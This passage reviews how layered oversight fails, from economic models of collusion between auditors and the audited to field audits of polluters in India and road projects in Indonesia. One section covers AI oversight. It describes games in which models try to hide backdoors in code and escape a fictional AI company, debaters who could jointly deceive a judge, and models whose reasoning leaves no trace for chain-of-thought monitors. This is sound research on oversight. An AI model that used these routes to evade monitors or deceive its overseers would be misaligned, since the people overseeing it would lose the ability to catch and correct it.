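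Faure-Grimaud and colleagues allow collusion in their model. The supervisor doesn't produce anything, but sees a signal about whether the agent's costs are low or high. The signal is soft information, meaning the supervisor can't prove what it saw. The agent also sees the signal, and knows its own costs exactly.

If the supervisor and the agent can't collude, the principal can learn the signal for free by asking both of them and punishing any disagreement. If they can collude, the principal has to make the supervisor bet on its own signal. Suppose the signal suggests low costs and is right 80% of the time. The supervisor and a low-cost agent could gain 2 between them if the supervisor reported the other signal. The principal can prevent this by paying the supervisor 2 if the agent turns out to have low costs and charging it 8 otherwise. The bet is fair, since 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 8 = 0, so a risk-neutral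 supervisor accepts it without extra pay.

A risk-averse supervisor would want compensation for taking such a bet, and one with limited liability couldn't pay the 8. The more risk-averse the supervisor is, the less the principal uses the signal.

Delegation adds no further loss in this model. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues prove that the principal does as well by contracting only with the supervisor, who then contracts with the agent, as by contracting with both under the best collusion-proof contract. Both the principal and a supervisor who writes the agent's contract want to leave the agent as little rent as possible.

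| Work | Middle level | Effect of delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Melumad and colleagues | Measurable contributions, suitable order of contracts | No loss |
| Faure-Grimaud and colleagues | Supervises only, may be risk-averse and collude | No loss compared with the best collusion-proof central contract |
| McAfee and McMillan | Risk-neutral, with limited liability | Possible loss |

In the second result, delegation has a lower standard to meet. If the supervisor is extremely risk-averse, delegation and central control perform equally well because both barely use the signal.

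The model also implies that a supervisor can know too much to be useful to the principal. A supervisor who knew the agent's costs exactly could pay the agent just enough to cover them, and the two would act like a single firm. The principal would then gain no more from supervision than if the supervisor knew nothing.

Faure-Grimaud and colleagues prove the equivalence only for two cost levels and two signals, and they mention a paper by Celik in which central contracts do strictly better under a different information structure. They also assume that secret deals are as enforceable as legal contracts. If secret deals are less enforceable, or if many supervisors are honest, the principal does better by dealing with both parties directly.

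### Rewards that grow up the chain

All these remedies need somebody at the top who won't take bribes. Laffont and Tirole assume that Congress acts in the public interest and admit that this is an oversimplification.

Raising the auditor's fine to 40 solves the problem at one level but makes it worse at the next. An official who discovers the deal between the lab and the auditor could now save them 50 by keeping quiet. Suppose a superior rechecks 20% of the official's cases, and all three are fined whenever a recheck finds a deal. To prevent a deal among them, the official's fine must be 200, because 0.2 × (50 + 200) = 50. The superior could then save everyone 250, so at the same recheck rate the superior's fine must be 1,000. The total at stake grows fivefold with each level, or doubles if the recheck rate is 50%.

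Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, proves a more general result. In his model, the first monitor can investigate a suspect, at a cost, and then accuse the suspect or close the case. After an accusation, a second monitor can investigate whether the first had any evidence, and so on up the chain. Each investigation may miss wrongdoing. A monitor who exposes the one below gets a reward, and the exposed monitor pays a fine.

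A monitor may sell its silence unless the reward for exposing the monitor below is at least as large as that monitor's fine. But the reward also tempts a monitor to make accusations without investigating. To prevent this, the expected fine for a false accusation must be at least as large as the reward. Since the monitor above sometimes misses false accusations, the actual fine must be larger than the reward. The reward for the monitor above must then be at least as large as that fine, so rewards rise with each level.

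Suppose an investigation finds wrongdoing half the time and no reward can exceed ten times the cost of investigating. Under Strulovici's formula, rewards must then grow by at least 5% per level, so they would exceed the limit within about 45 levels. He concludes that if rewards are limited, nobody in the chain investigates truthfully, including the first monitor. Once one monitor can't be trusted to investigate, the monitor below has nothing to gain from honest work, so that monitor can't be trusted either, and so on down the chain.

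Real chains have only a few levels, and nobody checks the last monitor. A purely self-interested last monitor therefore wouldn't investigate. The monitor below would then have no reason to investigate either, and so on down the chain.

The theorem assumes that monitors care only about money and that any two neighbours can make a deal that benefits both. Strulovici takes the result as evidence that institutions depend on ethical behaviour. Hurwicz had also relied partly on it. He called people "intervenors" if their ethical standards rule out corruption and they have enough power or respect to discourage it in the guardians below them. He thought such people existed but were rare, and that well-functioning societies try to choose them as judges and rulers. If the official at the top of the audit chain were honest, the original repair would work with an auditor's fine of only 40.

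Hurwicz also pointed out that some rules need no guardian, such as a ban on leaving a car park by the wrong exit, where a device slashes the tyres of any car that tries.

### Testing the monitor in secret

In *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, Rahman (2010; final version 2012) looks for a way to end the regress without adding more monitors. In his opening example, Ann owns a restaurant and pays Bob to check each night whether the money in the till matches the bills. Only Bob knows whether he checked. He can skip the work if Ann pays him the same whatever he reports, and if she pays extra for reporting a mismatch, he can report one without checking.

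In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes some money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob has to count the money to know which answer will earn his wage.

In the formal version, the owner of a firm occasionally asks a worker to shirk, without telling the monitor. Let μ be the probability that the owner asks for work, and let monitoring cost 1. The monitor earns

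- 1/μ for reporting "worked" when the owner asked for work
- 1/(1 − μ) for reporting "shirked" when the owner asked for shirking
- nothing for a report that doesn't match the request.

If μ is 0.9, these payments are about 1.11 and 10. A monitor who guesses earns 1 on average with either answer. A monitor who does the work always answers correctly and earns 2 on average, which leaves 1 after subtracting the cost of monitoring. The two options are therefore equally good, and slightly higher payments make monitoring strictly better.

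The worker obeys both requests because the owner pays for work only if the monitor confirms it, and never pays for shirking. Rahman notes that the owner could instead ask for something harmless, such as wearing socks of a different colour.

The US Transportation Security Administration tests its airport inspectors in a similar way, by superimposing images of bombs on their screens. Police departments have dropped wallets of marked money near officers on patrol to see whether the officers would hand them in.

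A regulator could apply the method to the auditor by asking the lab to plant a harmless violation in one audit out of ten. The auditor can't tell planted violations from real ones, so it has to look for both. A check costs the auditor 1 and finds a violation only half the time, so the bonus for finding a planted violation must be 20 to cover that cost (0.1 × 0.5 × 20 = 1). A payment of about 2.22 for a correct clean report keeps the auditor from always reporting a violation.

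Rahman's general theorem explains why nobody has to watch everything the monitor does. Some departures from the monitor's instructions change how often its reports match the secret requests, and the contract can punish those. Other departures leave the probability of every report unchanged, whatever the workers do. For example, an inspector might read the files in a different order. Such a departure reveals misconduct just as well, so the owner can let the monitor choose it. The monitor may then prefer another undetectable departure, but the same argument applies. Because the number of options is finite, the process must eventually reach a way of monitoring that the monitor doesn't want to change in any undetectable way.

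This doesn't quite achieve perfect behaviour, because the owner must sometimes ask for shirking. Otherwise the monitor could always report "worked" without looking. Rahman proves that the owner can get as close as desired to having everyone work with only rare monitoring, as long as some kind of monitoring can detect each form of misconduct. But getting closer requires larger payments. If the owner tests the monitor once in a thousand times, the bonus in the formula rises to 1,000, so an owner with a limited budget has to test more often.

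Reliance on secrecy is a bigger weakness. In the audit example, the lab knows when it has planted a violation and could tell the auditor. The auditor would then collect every payment without checking, and its average gain would rise from 2 to 4. In the nine audits out of ten with no planted violation, the lab could violate freely and gain 4 each time. Both would benefit, so the lab may not need to offer a bribe. Rahman acknowledges the problem but points out that keeping the secret is still an equilibrium. That is weak protection if the lab and auditor talk regularly. Planting the violation without the lab's knowledge would prevent this leak but would require access to the lab's systems.

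Strulovici notes that the scheme is also vulnerable to corruption between the principal and the agent. If an official at the regulator sold the lab a list of the planned tests, the lab could pass it on to the auditor.

Finally, the principal has to keep its promises. Rahman explains that the scheme would break down if the worker were also the principal, because the worker could ignore its own request and avoid paying the monitor. A lab that hires its own auditor, sets the tests and pays the bonuses would face the same temptation. The method lets an honest principal test a monitor, but somebody still has to ensure that the principal is honest.

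### Guards in a circle

A circle of monitors has no top level. In Hurwicz's proposal, as Strulovici describes it, B monitors A, C monitors how B monitors A, and A monitors how C monitors B.

Suppose three inspectorates check one another in this way. Each check costs 1 and has a 0.5 chance of exposing an inspectorate that has skipped its own check. An inspectorate that is caught is fined 10. If the other two do their jobs, an inspectorate that skips its check saves 1 but faces an expected fine of 5. Honest work by all three is therefore an equilibrium, even without a fourth inspectorate.

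But neglect by all three is an equilibrium too. When nobody checks, neglect goes uncaught, so an inspectorate that started checking would lose 1 and gain nothing. Either something else must put the circle in the good equilibrium, or inspectorates must be rewarded for catching neglect. With a reward of 3, an inspectorate that checks while the others don't would gain 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, so neglect by all three would no longer be an equilibrium.

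But the reward doesn't prevent bribery. An inspectorate caught neglecting its work would pay up to 10 to avoid the fine, and the inspectorate that caught it would accept anything above 3. Strulovici considers the circle especially vulnerable to collusion because monitors have indirect control over their own monitors. If B threatens to report A, A can threaten to report C, whose job is to check B. He adds that real monitors are rarely monitored by their own targets, even indirectly.

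## Error rates across levels and failures that coincide

Oversight can fail even when nobody takes a bribe and everyone does the work, because honest people make mistakes and well-run tests sometimes give wrong results. Adding a level catches some of these errors, but it catches fewer if the levels tend to miss the same cases.

### Three checks with a shared blind spot

Suppose three checks each miss 10% of violations, and a violation escapes only if all three miss it. If the misses are independent, 0.1³ = 0.1% of violations escape.

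Now suppose that 2% of violations defeat all three checks at once, perhaps because all three use the same test data. Each check still misses 10% in total, so it misses about 8.16% of the other violations. The share that escapes is

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0816³ ≈ 2.05%,

which is about twenty times higher. Engineers call this common-cause failure.

Measuring each check separately can't reveal the blind spot, because the miss rate is 10% with or without it. It shows up only in how often the checks fail together. The third check catches 90% of the violations that got past the first two if misses are independent, but about 23% if the checks share the blind spot.

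More checks of the same kind barely help:

| Number of checks | Escape rate, independent misses | Escape rate, 2% blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.65% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.004% |

A different kind of check helps much more. If a regulator replaced one of the three checks with one that also missed 10% of violations, but independently of the other two, the escape rate would fall to 0.1 × 2.65%, or about 0.27%. The repeat audits that *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests would therefore help most if the second auditor used different methods from the first.

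Requiring every check to pass also increases false alarms. If each check wrongly flags 10% of harmless cases, and the errors are independent, three checks together flag 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27% of them. A majority vote does not favour one kind of error over the other.

### Majorities of majorities

If three people vote and each is wrong with probability p, the majority is wrong when exactly two are wrong or all three are. With independent errors, the probability is

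3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

If three people each err independently with probability p = 10%, their majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time. A majority vote among three such groups reduces the error to 0.23%, and a third round, with 27 people in all, reduces it to 0.0016%.

In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, John von Neumann (1952) studied how to build reliable machines from components that sometimes fail. One of his main tools was a component that takes a majority vote. He regarded error as an essential part of the process, not an outside accident. As Gács (1986) describes the model, each component fails with a constant probability.

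A flat vote, in which everyone votes once and a simple majority wins, needs the same number of people:

| Members | Error, nested | Error, flat | Members needed to control the result, nested | Members needed, flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.8% | 2.8% | 2 | 2 |
| 9 | 0.23% | 0.09% | 4 | 5 |
| 27 | 0.0016% | 0.000006% | 8 | 14 |

Nesting protects well against accidents, though a flat vote protects even better. The practical advantage of nesting is that nobody has to compare more than three answers.

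Nested majority voting is much weaker against deliberate capture. To control 27 nested members, an attacker needs two of the three blocks of nine, two of the three groups in each of those blocks, and two of the three people in each of those groups. Those 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 people can defeat the other 19. With a fourth round, 16 people out of 81 would be enough.

The eight have to be in the right places. Of the 2,220,075 ways to choose eight members out of 27, only 2,187 give control, or about one in a thousand. Assigning people to groups by lottery after the attacker has recruited them would therefore remove most of the danger from an attacker with only eight recruits. Publishing the organisation chart increases the danger, because the attacker can use it to choose which eight to recruit.

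Voting helps only if each member is right more often than not. On a hard question where each is wrong 60% of the time, three rounds of voting raise the error to 65%, 72% and then 80%. Even when voting does help, if whoever announces the final result gets it wrong 1% of the time, the error stays at around 1% or more, however many people vote. *Lectures on Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms* (Leverentz and Thomas, 2018) summarises von Neumann's result as showing that enough redundancy can drive the probability of error to zero, but there is no redundancy in a single announcer.

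A shared blind spot raises the error rate most. If each member is wrong in 10% of cases, including 2% of all cases that fool every member, the 27 nested members together are wrong in 2.0003% of cases, more than a thousand times the rate for independent errors.

### Weaker AI models overseeing stronger ones

In nested scalable oversight, a trusted AI model oversees a somewhat stronger one. If the oversight succeeds, the stronger model becomes trusted and oversees an even stronger one. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated how often such a chain would work.

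They had language models play four games against each other. In each game, a "Guard" tries to keep control and a "Houdini" tries to get past it. They used 14 models, though one of them refused to play one game and another was unavailable for a second. The results gave each model two Elo ratings per game, one for each role. Elo ratings come from chess and predict the chance of winning from the difference between two ratings:

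Guard's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating)/400)).

Equal ratings give 50%. A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins one game in eleven, or about 9%.

Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which model gave the better answer. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is able enough to play, then rise in a straight line, then level off once more ability no longer helps. Skill at a simple counting game with a known best strategy followed this pattern. For the four oversight games, they fitted whichever parts of the pattern the data supported.

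| Game | What Houdini tries to do | What the Guard tries to do | Who improves with general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Stay hidden among five villagers while eliminating them | Identify and vote out the hidden player | Both, Guards faster |
| Debate | Win an argument for an assigned answer | Judge which answer is right | Mainly Guards |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a flaw in a working program | Spot the flaw | Both, Houdinis faster |
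| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | Prevent the escape | Mainly Guards |

The result for Backdoor Code looks the most worrying, but it arose because more able models were better at producing backdoors that worked. Among working backdoors, those written by stronger models were no more likely to fool the Guard. The stronger models' advantage might therefore shrink once nearly all backdoors work.

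### How many steps a chain should have

Engels and colleagues calculated each chain's probability of success from the fitted ratings, without running any chains. They multiplied the Guard's chances of winning at every step, because a single failure breaks the chain.

Adding steps has two effects. Each Guard faces an opponent closer to its own ability, which makes each step easier, but there are more steps at which the chain can fail. Suppose game ratings rise point for point with general ability, and a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of the same general ability. The target model is 800 points more able than the first Guard. The formula then gives these results:

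| Steps | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 4 | 33% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 20 | 9% |

Four steps are best here. If the Guard had no advantage at equal ability, a single step would be best, with about a 1% chance of success. Engels and colleagues prove that one step is also best in games very hard for the Guard. Intermediate overseers help only if the game itself favours the overseer.

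For a target 400 points more able than the first Guard, the best number of steps gave these estimates:

| Game | Estimated success of the chain |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Success generally falls as the gap grows. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the best number of steps rises with the gap. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best for medium gaps and one step is best for large ones.

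The figure for Debate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. All four figures are also extrapolations, since the models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377 and the largest gap in the experiments was therefore 274 points. The games were played in early 2025, and the strongest player was a version of GPT-4o, far behind current models. Engels and colleagues told the models to behave deceptively, and models following that instruction may be poor substitutes for one that has learned to deceive.

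The calculation treats the steps as independent. When every step has to succeed, failures that coincide make overall success more likely, whereas they make it less likely when one success is enough, as with the three checks. If four steps each succeed 90% of the time, all four succeed 66% of the time if they are independent, but 90% of the time if their failures always coincide.

That helps little if the success rates are wrong. In the experiments, the researchers told each model acting as Guard to play that role. In a real chain, every Guard after the first is a model that passed the previous check, perhaps narrowly, and it may be less loyal than the models in the experiments. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependencies between steps could make errors compound or shrink.

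They also point out that a company may have to repeat the whole process for each new generation of models. If each attempt has a 10% chance of permanent failure, the chance of still being in control falls below half by the seventh generation.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) combines methods for making AI agents cautious with conformal techniques, which use data from past cases to limit the rate of errors. The combination gives formal guarantees for an agent that acts over many steps while in use. These guarantees complement estimates of how a chain would perform.

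### What debate can guarantee

Researchers have also proved mathematical results about debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a human judge decides who wins. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that writes a large change to a program. Its opponent claims that one function returns the wrong value. The first system traces through the function, and the opponent disputes a single step, which uses a library of existing code. They end up disagreeing about which version of the library is installed, which the judge can check without understanding the program.

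Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. They proved that a judge with limited computing power can settle a question far too complex to solve alone, if the debaters keep breaking it into simpler ones. But their proof assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power.

Without that assumption, a long argument can contain an error that nobody can find. Suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into four ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob runs a quick test and learns that the number isn't prime, so he knows that at least one of the claims is false. To find out which, he would have to factor the number, which is impractical if it is large enough. Alice may not know where the error is either.

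Alice divides each range Bob challenges into four smaller ones. If only one claim in each round is false and Bob has to guess, his chance of following the error through ten rounds is 1/4¹⁰, or about one in a million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this the obfuscated arguments problem and note that it arose in earlier experiments without anyone planning it.

One solution, doubly-efficient debate, requires the debaters to write out the complete argument in a form people can judge. An honest debater then needs only a reasonable amount of computing power, but the debate loses its main advantage, the ability to concentrate on a small part of a long argument.

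### Betting on where the error is

In prover-estimator debate, Bob no longer has to find the error. Each debate works as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that the claim in question is true.
2. Alice breaks the claim into subclaims, and Bob gives probabilities for them, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
3. Alice picks one subclaim for the next round and bets that Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
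4. The next round breaks that subclaim down further. Alice's bet wins if Bob's new probabilities imply that his old one was wrong in the direction she named. In the last round, human judgement settles the bet.

Suppose exactly one of four subclaims is false, but neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 75% probability of being true, and also says that exactly one is false, so the main claim must be false. If Alice bets that 75% is too low for one of them, she gains 0.25 if it is true and loses 0.75 if it is false. Her average gain is

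0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.

The opposite bet also gains nothing on average. Alice can profit from an obfuscated argument only if she knows more than Bob about where the error is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob, with not much more computing power than Alice, can always find probabilities that she can't reliably beat.

But Bob can now attack a correct argument by casting a little doubt on many of its subclaims, so an honest prover needs an argument whose conclusion is not too sensitive to small errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε.

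Suppose a conclusion is right only if all 100 steps behind it are right. If each step is wrong 1% of the time and no two are ever wrong together, one is always wrong, so ρ is 100. Now suppose the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do. Overturning the majority would take serious flaws in a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is only 4.

For a debate with d levels of subclaims, the theorem has two parts:

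- **Completeness.** On nearly all questions, an honest prover with a suitable argument has an expected score of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does.
- **Soundness.** For every prover, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average score to at most (share of correct answers)/ρ^(d+1) + η, where more computing power for the estimator makes η smaller.

Scores can therefore show whether training has worked, since a prover that often answers wrongly can't score as high as one that almost always answers correctly. If the debaters also reach a suitable equilibrium, in which the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator responds to it, the prover answers nearly all questions correctly.

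### The assumptions behind the proof

For an honest prover to win, the theorem requires it to know at least one stable way to break the question down into subclaims it can answer correctly. Some true claims can't be broken down this way, or the prover can't find how, and the protocol rejects them. Soundness doesn't depend on stability, so an unstable argument for a false claim still fails.

Both parts require questions where "yes" and "no" answers each have a proof that can be checked in steps, with human judgement available at the end. The number of subclaims per round, q, must also be small, because the computation the estimator needs includes a factor of 2^(3q). That factor is about 4,000 for four subclaims and over a billion for ten.

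The reduction in training debates also depends on stability. With ρ = 2 and ten rounds, training needs on the order of a thousand debates to get a useful signal, compared with a million when Bob guesses among four subclaims. For an argument that fails if any of its four subclaims fails, ρ is 4 and there is no reduction.

The guarantee also applies only to averages over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic errors in human judgement as an open problem. If the same mistaken belief affects the judge in every debate, more debates won't correct it, just as adding voters doesn't help when a case misleads all of them.

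The debaters' scores always add up to zero, so they can't both gain within the debate. But as with the other components, the proof applies to debaters who care about their score in this game, and it doesn't cover what they might want outside it. Engels and colleagues warn that advanced debaters might work together to deceive the judge.

Proofs can contain mistakes too. The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three researchers who joined as authors found the error and fixed it in the version dated July 2026. An institution that relies on a proved component may want people who didn't write the proof to check it.

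### Monitors that rely on the same reasoning

Many current AI models write out their reasoning before they act, which overseers can then read. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers now commonly have one language model monitor another by reviewing its actions, its written reasoning or both. It defines an AI agent as monitorable to the extent that overseers can catch it doing something undesirable.

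Their report accompanies *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), an article by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models before release. The Institute found that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than it had expected.

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), an OpenAI study, examines two abilities that may affect how well a model can be monitored through its written reasoning. One is solving problems without writing out the reasoning, and the other is controlling what the written reasoning contains. The researchers found that models better at predicting text also reason better without writing anything down. Some later forms of training can increase a model's control over what it writes. The researchers call these abilities imperfect measures of monitorability,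 but they expect more intelligent models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

This matters for multi-level oversight because several levels may read the same text. Suppose a lab, an auditor and a regulator each run a monitor on a model's written reasoning, and each monitor misses 10% of violations. At first, 2% of violations leave no trace in the reasoning, so all three monitors miss them, and about 2.05% of violations escape all three. Later, 8% leave no trace. If the monitors have become better at catching the rest, each may still miss 10% in total. Tracking only their separate miss rates would then not reveal that the share escaping all three has risen to 8%.

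Better monitors of the same kind can't reduce the share of missed violations below 8%, because the text contains no evidence of those violations. If one of the three levels instead used evidence that didn't depend on the written reasoning, and still missed 10% of violations independently of the others, about 0.8% of violations would escape all three levels.

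## Field evidence from layered inspection

The running example uses invented fines and detection rates, but in India and Indonesia, researchers measured what happened when real overseers checked factories and building projects. Both experiments varied two kinds of oversight at once, which shows, at least roughly, whether one layer adds anything to another.

### How Gujarat's pollution audits worked

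Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required environmental audits by outside firms since 1996. Its High Court introduced them because government inspections weren't controlling pollution. Plants with high pollution potential must submit an audit every year. The auditor visits in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

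Plants in this system chose and paid their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that this had largely corrupted the reports, even though the system has strong safeguards on paper. An audit firm can't serve a plant for more than three years in a row, auditors need a new certificate every two years, and those who file false reports can lose it. A plant that files no audit can lose its water and electricity.

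Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a complete set of measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost an auditor about 40,000 rupees. Judging by these prices alone, many auditors must have skipped some of the readings.

The regulator thought the reports were useless and barely reviewed them. Industry then went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the regulator never followed them up, but lost. Auditors had little reason to report honestly because the regulator wasn't reading, and their dishonesty gave the regulator little reason to start. Hurwicz's circle of guards can get stuck in the same way, with each party neglecting its work because the others do.

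### Changing four links at once

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat during 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a reformed audit, which differed from the ordinary one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
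- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings. They came unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The recheck rate happens to match the one in the running example, but these rechecks were much stronger than a review of working papers because the colleges measured the pollution again. Duflo and colleagues regard them as a good substitute for the secret tests Rahman proposed. Pollution varies somewhat at random, so an auditor can't guess what a second measurement will show.

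Late in the second year, the colleges also rechecked some plants with ordinary audits, without telling the auditors beforehand. These are the approximate results for all pollutants:

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Within the legal limit, according to rechecks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

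Assuming auditors never invented violations, ordinary audits revealed about a third of the readings that broke the limit, and reformed audits revealed about 86%.

Some of the difference could have arisen even if auditors reported honestly, because plants knew the audit dates in advance and could run their filters for the day. But the readings for particles in chimney gases look made up. Ordinary auditors reported 73% of them just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% in the rechecks. Auditors working under the reform still reported 39% of readings in that range, compared with 14% in the rechecks, so the reform didn't end false reporting.

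In the second year, fifteen audit firms worked under both systems, and Duflo and colleagues found that the same firms reported more violations at plants with reformed audits, so better auditors don't explain the improvement. The auditor guarantee in the running example predicts the same result, because it depends on what the auditor gains and loses, whoever the auditor is.

### From honest reports to less pollution

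Six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants with reformed audits. Water pollution accounted for most of the difference, and there was no clear change in air pollution. The size of the difference depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Limiting the influence of the most extreme 1% of readings reduces the difference to 0.11 standard deviations.

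The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance. The dirtiest plants had cut their pollution, but many remained above the limit.

The regulator's penalties explain this pattern. When its own inspectors found pollution up to 1.5 times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in less than 10% of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%. An honest report was therefore a much more serious threat to extreme polluters than to plants slightly over the limit. Independence and truthful reporting had largely been restored, but enforcement after detection was reliable only for the most extreme polluters, and those were the plants that changed their behaviour.

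Each year, about 30% of the plants with reformed audits filed no report, roughly the same share as before the experiment. Some had closed or changed their products, but others risked a penalty. Not filing is the kind of illegal strategy that Hurwicz wanted theorists to include in the true game.

### What the package can't separate

Every plant in the treatment group got all parts of the reform at once, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. There were too few plants to test the parts separately. Duflo and colleagues also argue that some parts wouldn't work alone. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with rechecks. Without rechecks, auditors could simply keep the higher pay or return some of it to the plant.

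Reported pollution at plants with reformed audits had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when auditors began to receive pay for accuracy. There was no similar jump at the other plants. This suggests that the pay had its own effect, although nobody randomised its introduction and something else may have changed at the same time. The earlier parts of the package also had an effect, since auditors were already reporting higher pollution before the pay changed.

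Accuracy pay was probably too small to prevent bribery by itself. The highest and lowest rates differed by 17,500 rupees (about $350) per audit. Plants that installed pollution-control equipment paid about $17,000 on average, according to *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (2018), so a false report that spared a plant this expense would be worth far more to the plant than the auditor could lose in pay. The collusion-proof condition would fail unless auditors also feared losing future work or found it hard to strike deals with plants they hadn't chosen.

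The researchers also acted as the experiment's honest top level by assigning the auditors, raising the money and organising the rechecks. A permanent system would need somebody else to do this for years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people doing the rechecks might eventually collude with the auditors. Duflo reports in *Truth telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* that the Gujarat regulator began to change its rules to make audits more independent.

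### Twice as many inspections

The same researchers simultaneously ran a second experiment in Gujarat, on the regulator's own inspections. They doubled the inspection rate for half of 960 plants and required the regulator to assign the extra inspections at random (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*).

Compliance barely changed. Without either reform, 61.4% of pollution readings were within the limit. Extra inspections raised that share by 3.7 percentage points, an effect only just distinguishable from chance.

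Duflo and colleagues attribute the small effect of the random inspections to poor targeting, because these inspections found fewer extreme polluters than the regulator's usual ones. Using a model fitted to the data, they estimate that inspections chosen by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number chosen at random. A weaker response to the findings can't explain the small effect, because the officials who decided on penalties didn't know which inspections belonged to the experiment and treated similar violations similarly in both groups.

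The regulator seems to know things about plants that its records don't contain. At the end of the experiment, the researchers measured pollution at each plant but didn't give the regulator the results. Over the following year, plants whose pollution was more than five times the limit received, on average, about 0.67 more inspections than plants within the limit, after adjusting for size, industry and past readings. The average plant had about 1.4 inspections that year.

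The lab guarantee in the running example uses a single detection probability, so doubling that probability should double the expected fine. In Gujarat, the expected penalty also depended on which plant inspectors visited. For a plant slightly over the limit, the chance of a serious penalty was small even when doubled. Slides from the International Growth Centre (IGC, 2023) cite both Gujarat studies to show that penalties under this kind of regulation are large but infrequent.

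Randomly assigning auditors therefore helped in one experiment because plants could no longer pick a lenient one. In the other, randomly choosing inspection targets probably hurt because it kept the regulator from using what it knew. An institution could let the regulator decide which plants need a visit and use a lottery to decide who goes. This would suit a regulator that is honest but short of staff. If officials might take bribes to avoid certain plants, some random visits would still be worthwhile.

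Because the two experiments overlapped, they also provide a direct test of adding one layer to another. About half the plants in each audit group received extra inspections. According to the supplement by Duflo and colleagues, the estimated effects on compliance were:

| Change | Effect on readings within the limit |
|---|---|
| Extra inspections only | +3.7 points |
| Reformed audits only | +2.9 points |
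| Both | +2.9 points |

The second layer added nothing by this estimate, but the estimate is very imprecise. The combined effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 points below the sum of the separate effects to 3 points above it. The audit study reports its main pollution results only for plants without extra inspections, so they don't show how the audit reform works alongside extra inspections.

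### Auditors and villagers in Java

An Indonesian experiment compared inspection from above with monitoring by the people meant to benefit. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 villages in Java that were about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A national programme gave a typical village about $8,800 for such work. An elected village team bought the materials, hired the workers, and had to explain its spending at open meetings before receiving the next instalment.

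Olken randomly chose 283 villages to receive a guaranteed audit. Government auditors normally visited about 4% of projects. In the chosen villages, the project team learned before construction began that auditors would come and read their findings aloud at a village meeting.

A separate lottery determined how much help villagers got in monitoring the project themselves. About a third of the villages received hundreds of invitations to the accountability meetings. Another third received the invitations and anonymous comment forms, which were summarised at the meetings.

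To measure theft, engineers dug samples out of the finished roads to see how much material the builders had used. They also surveyed local prices and asked villagers what the workers had earned. Some material always gets lost during construction, so Olken built test roads to allow for that. He compared the resulting cost estimates with the official accounts and found that an average of 24% of the reported spending was missing.

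The promise of an audit reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points. Any bribery of the auditors didn't cancel this effect. This matters for the theory because more audits might merely have passed some of the stolen money up to the auditors.

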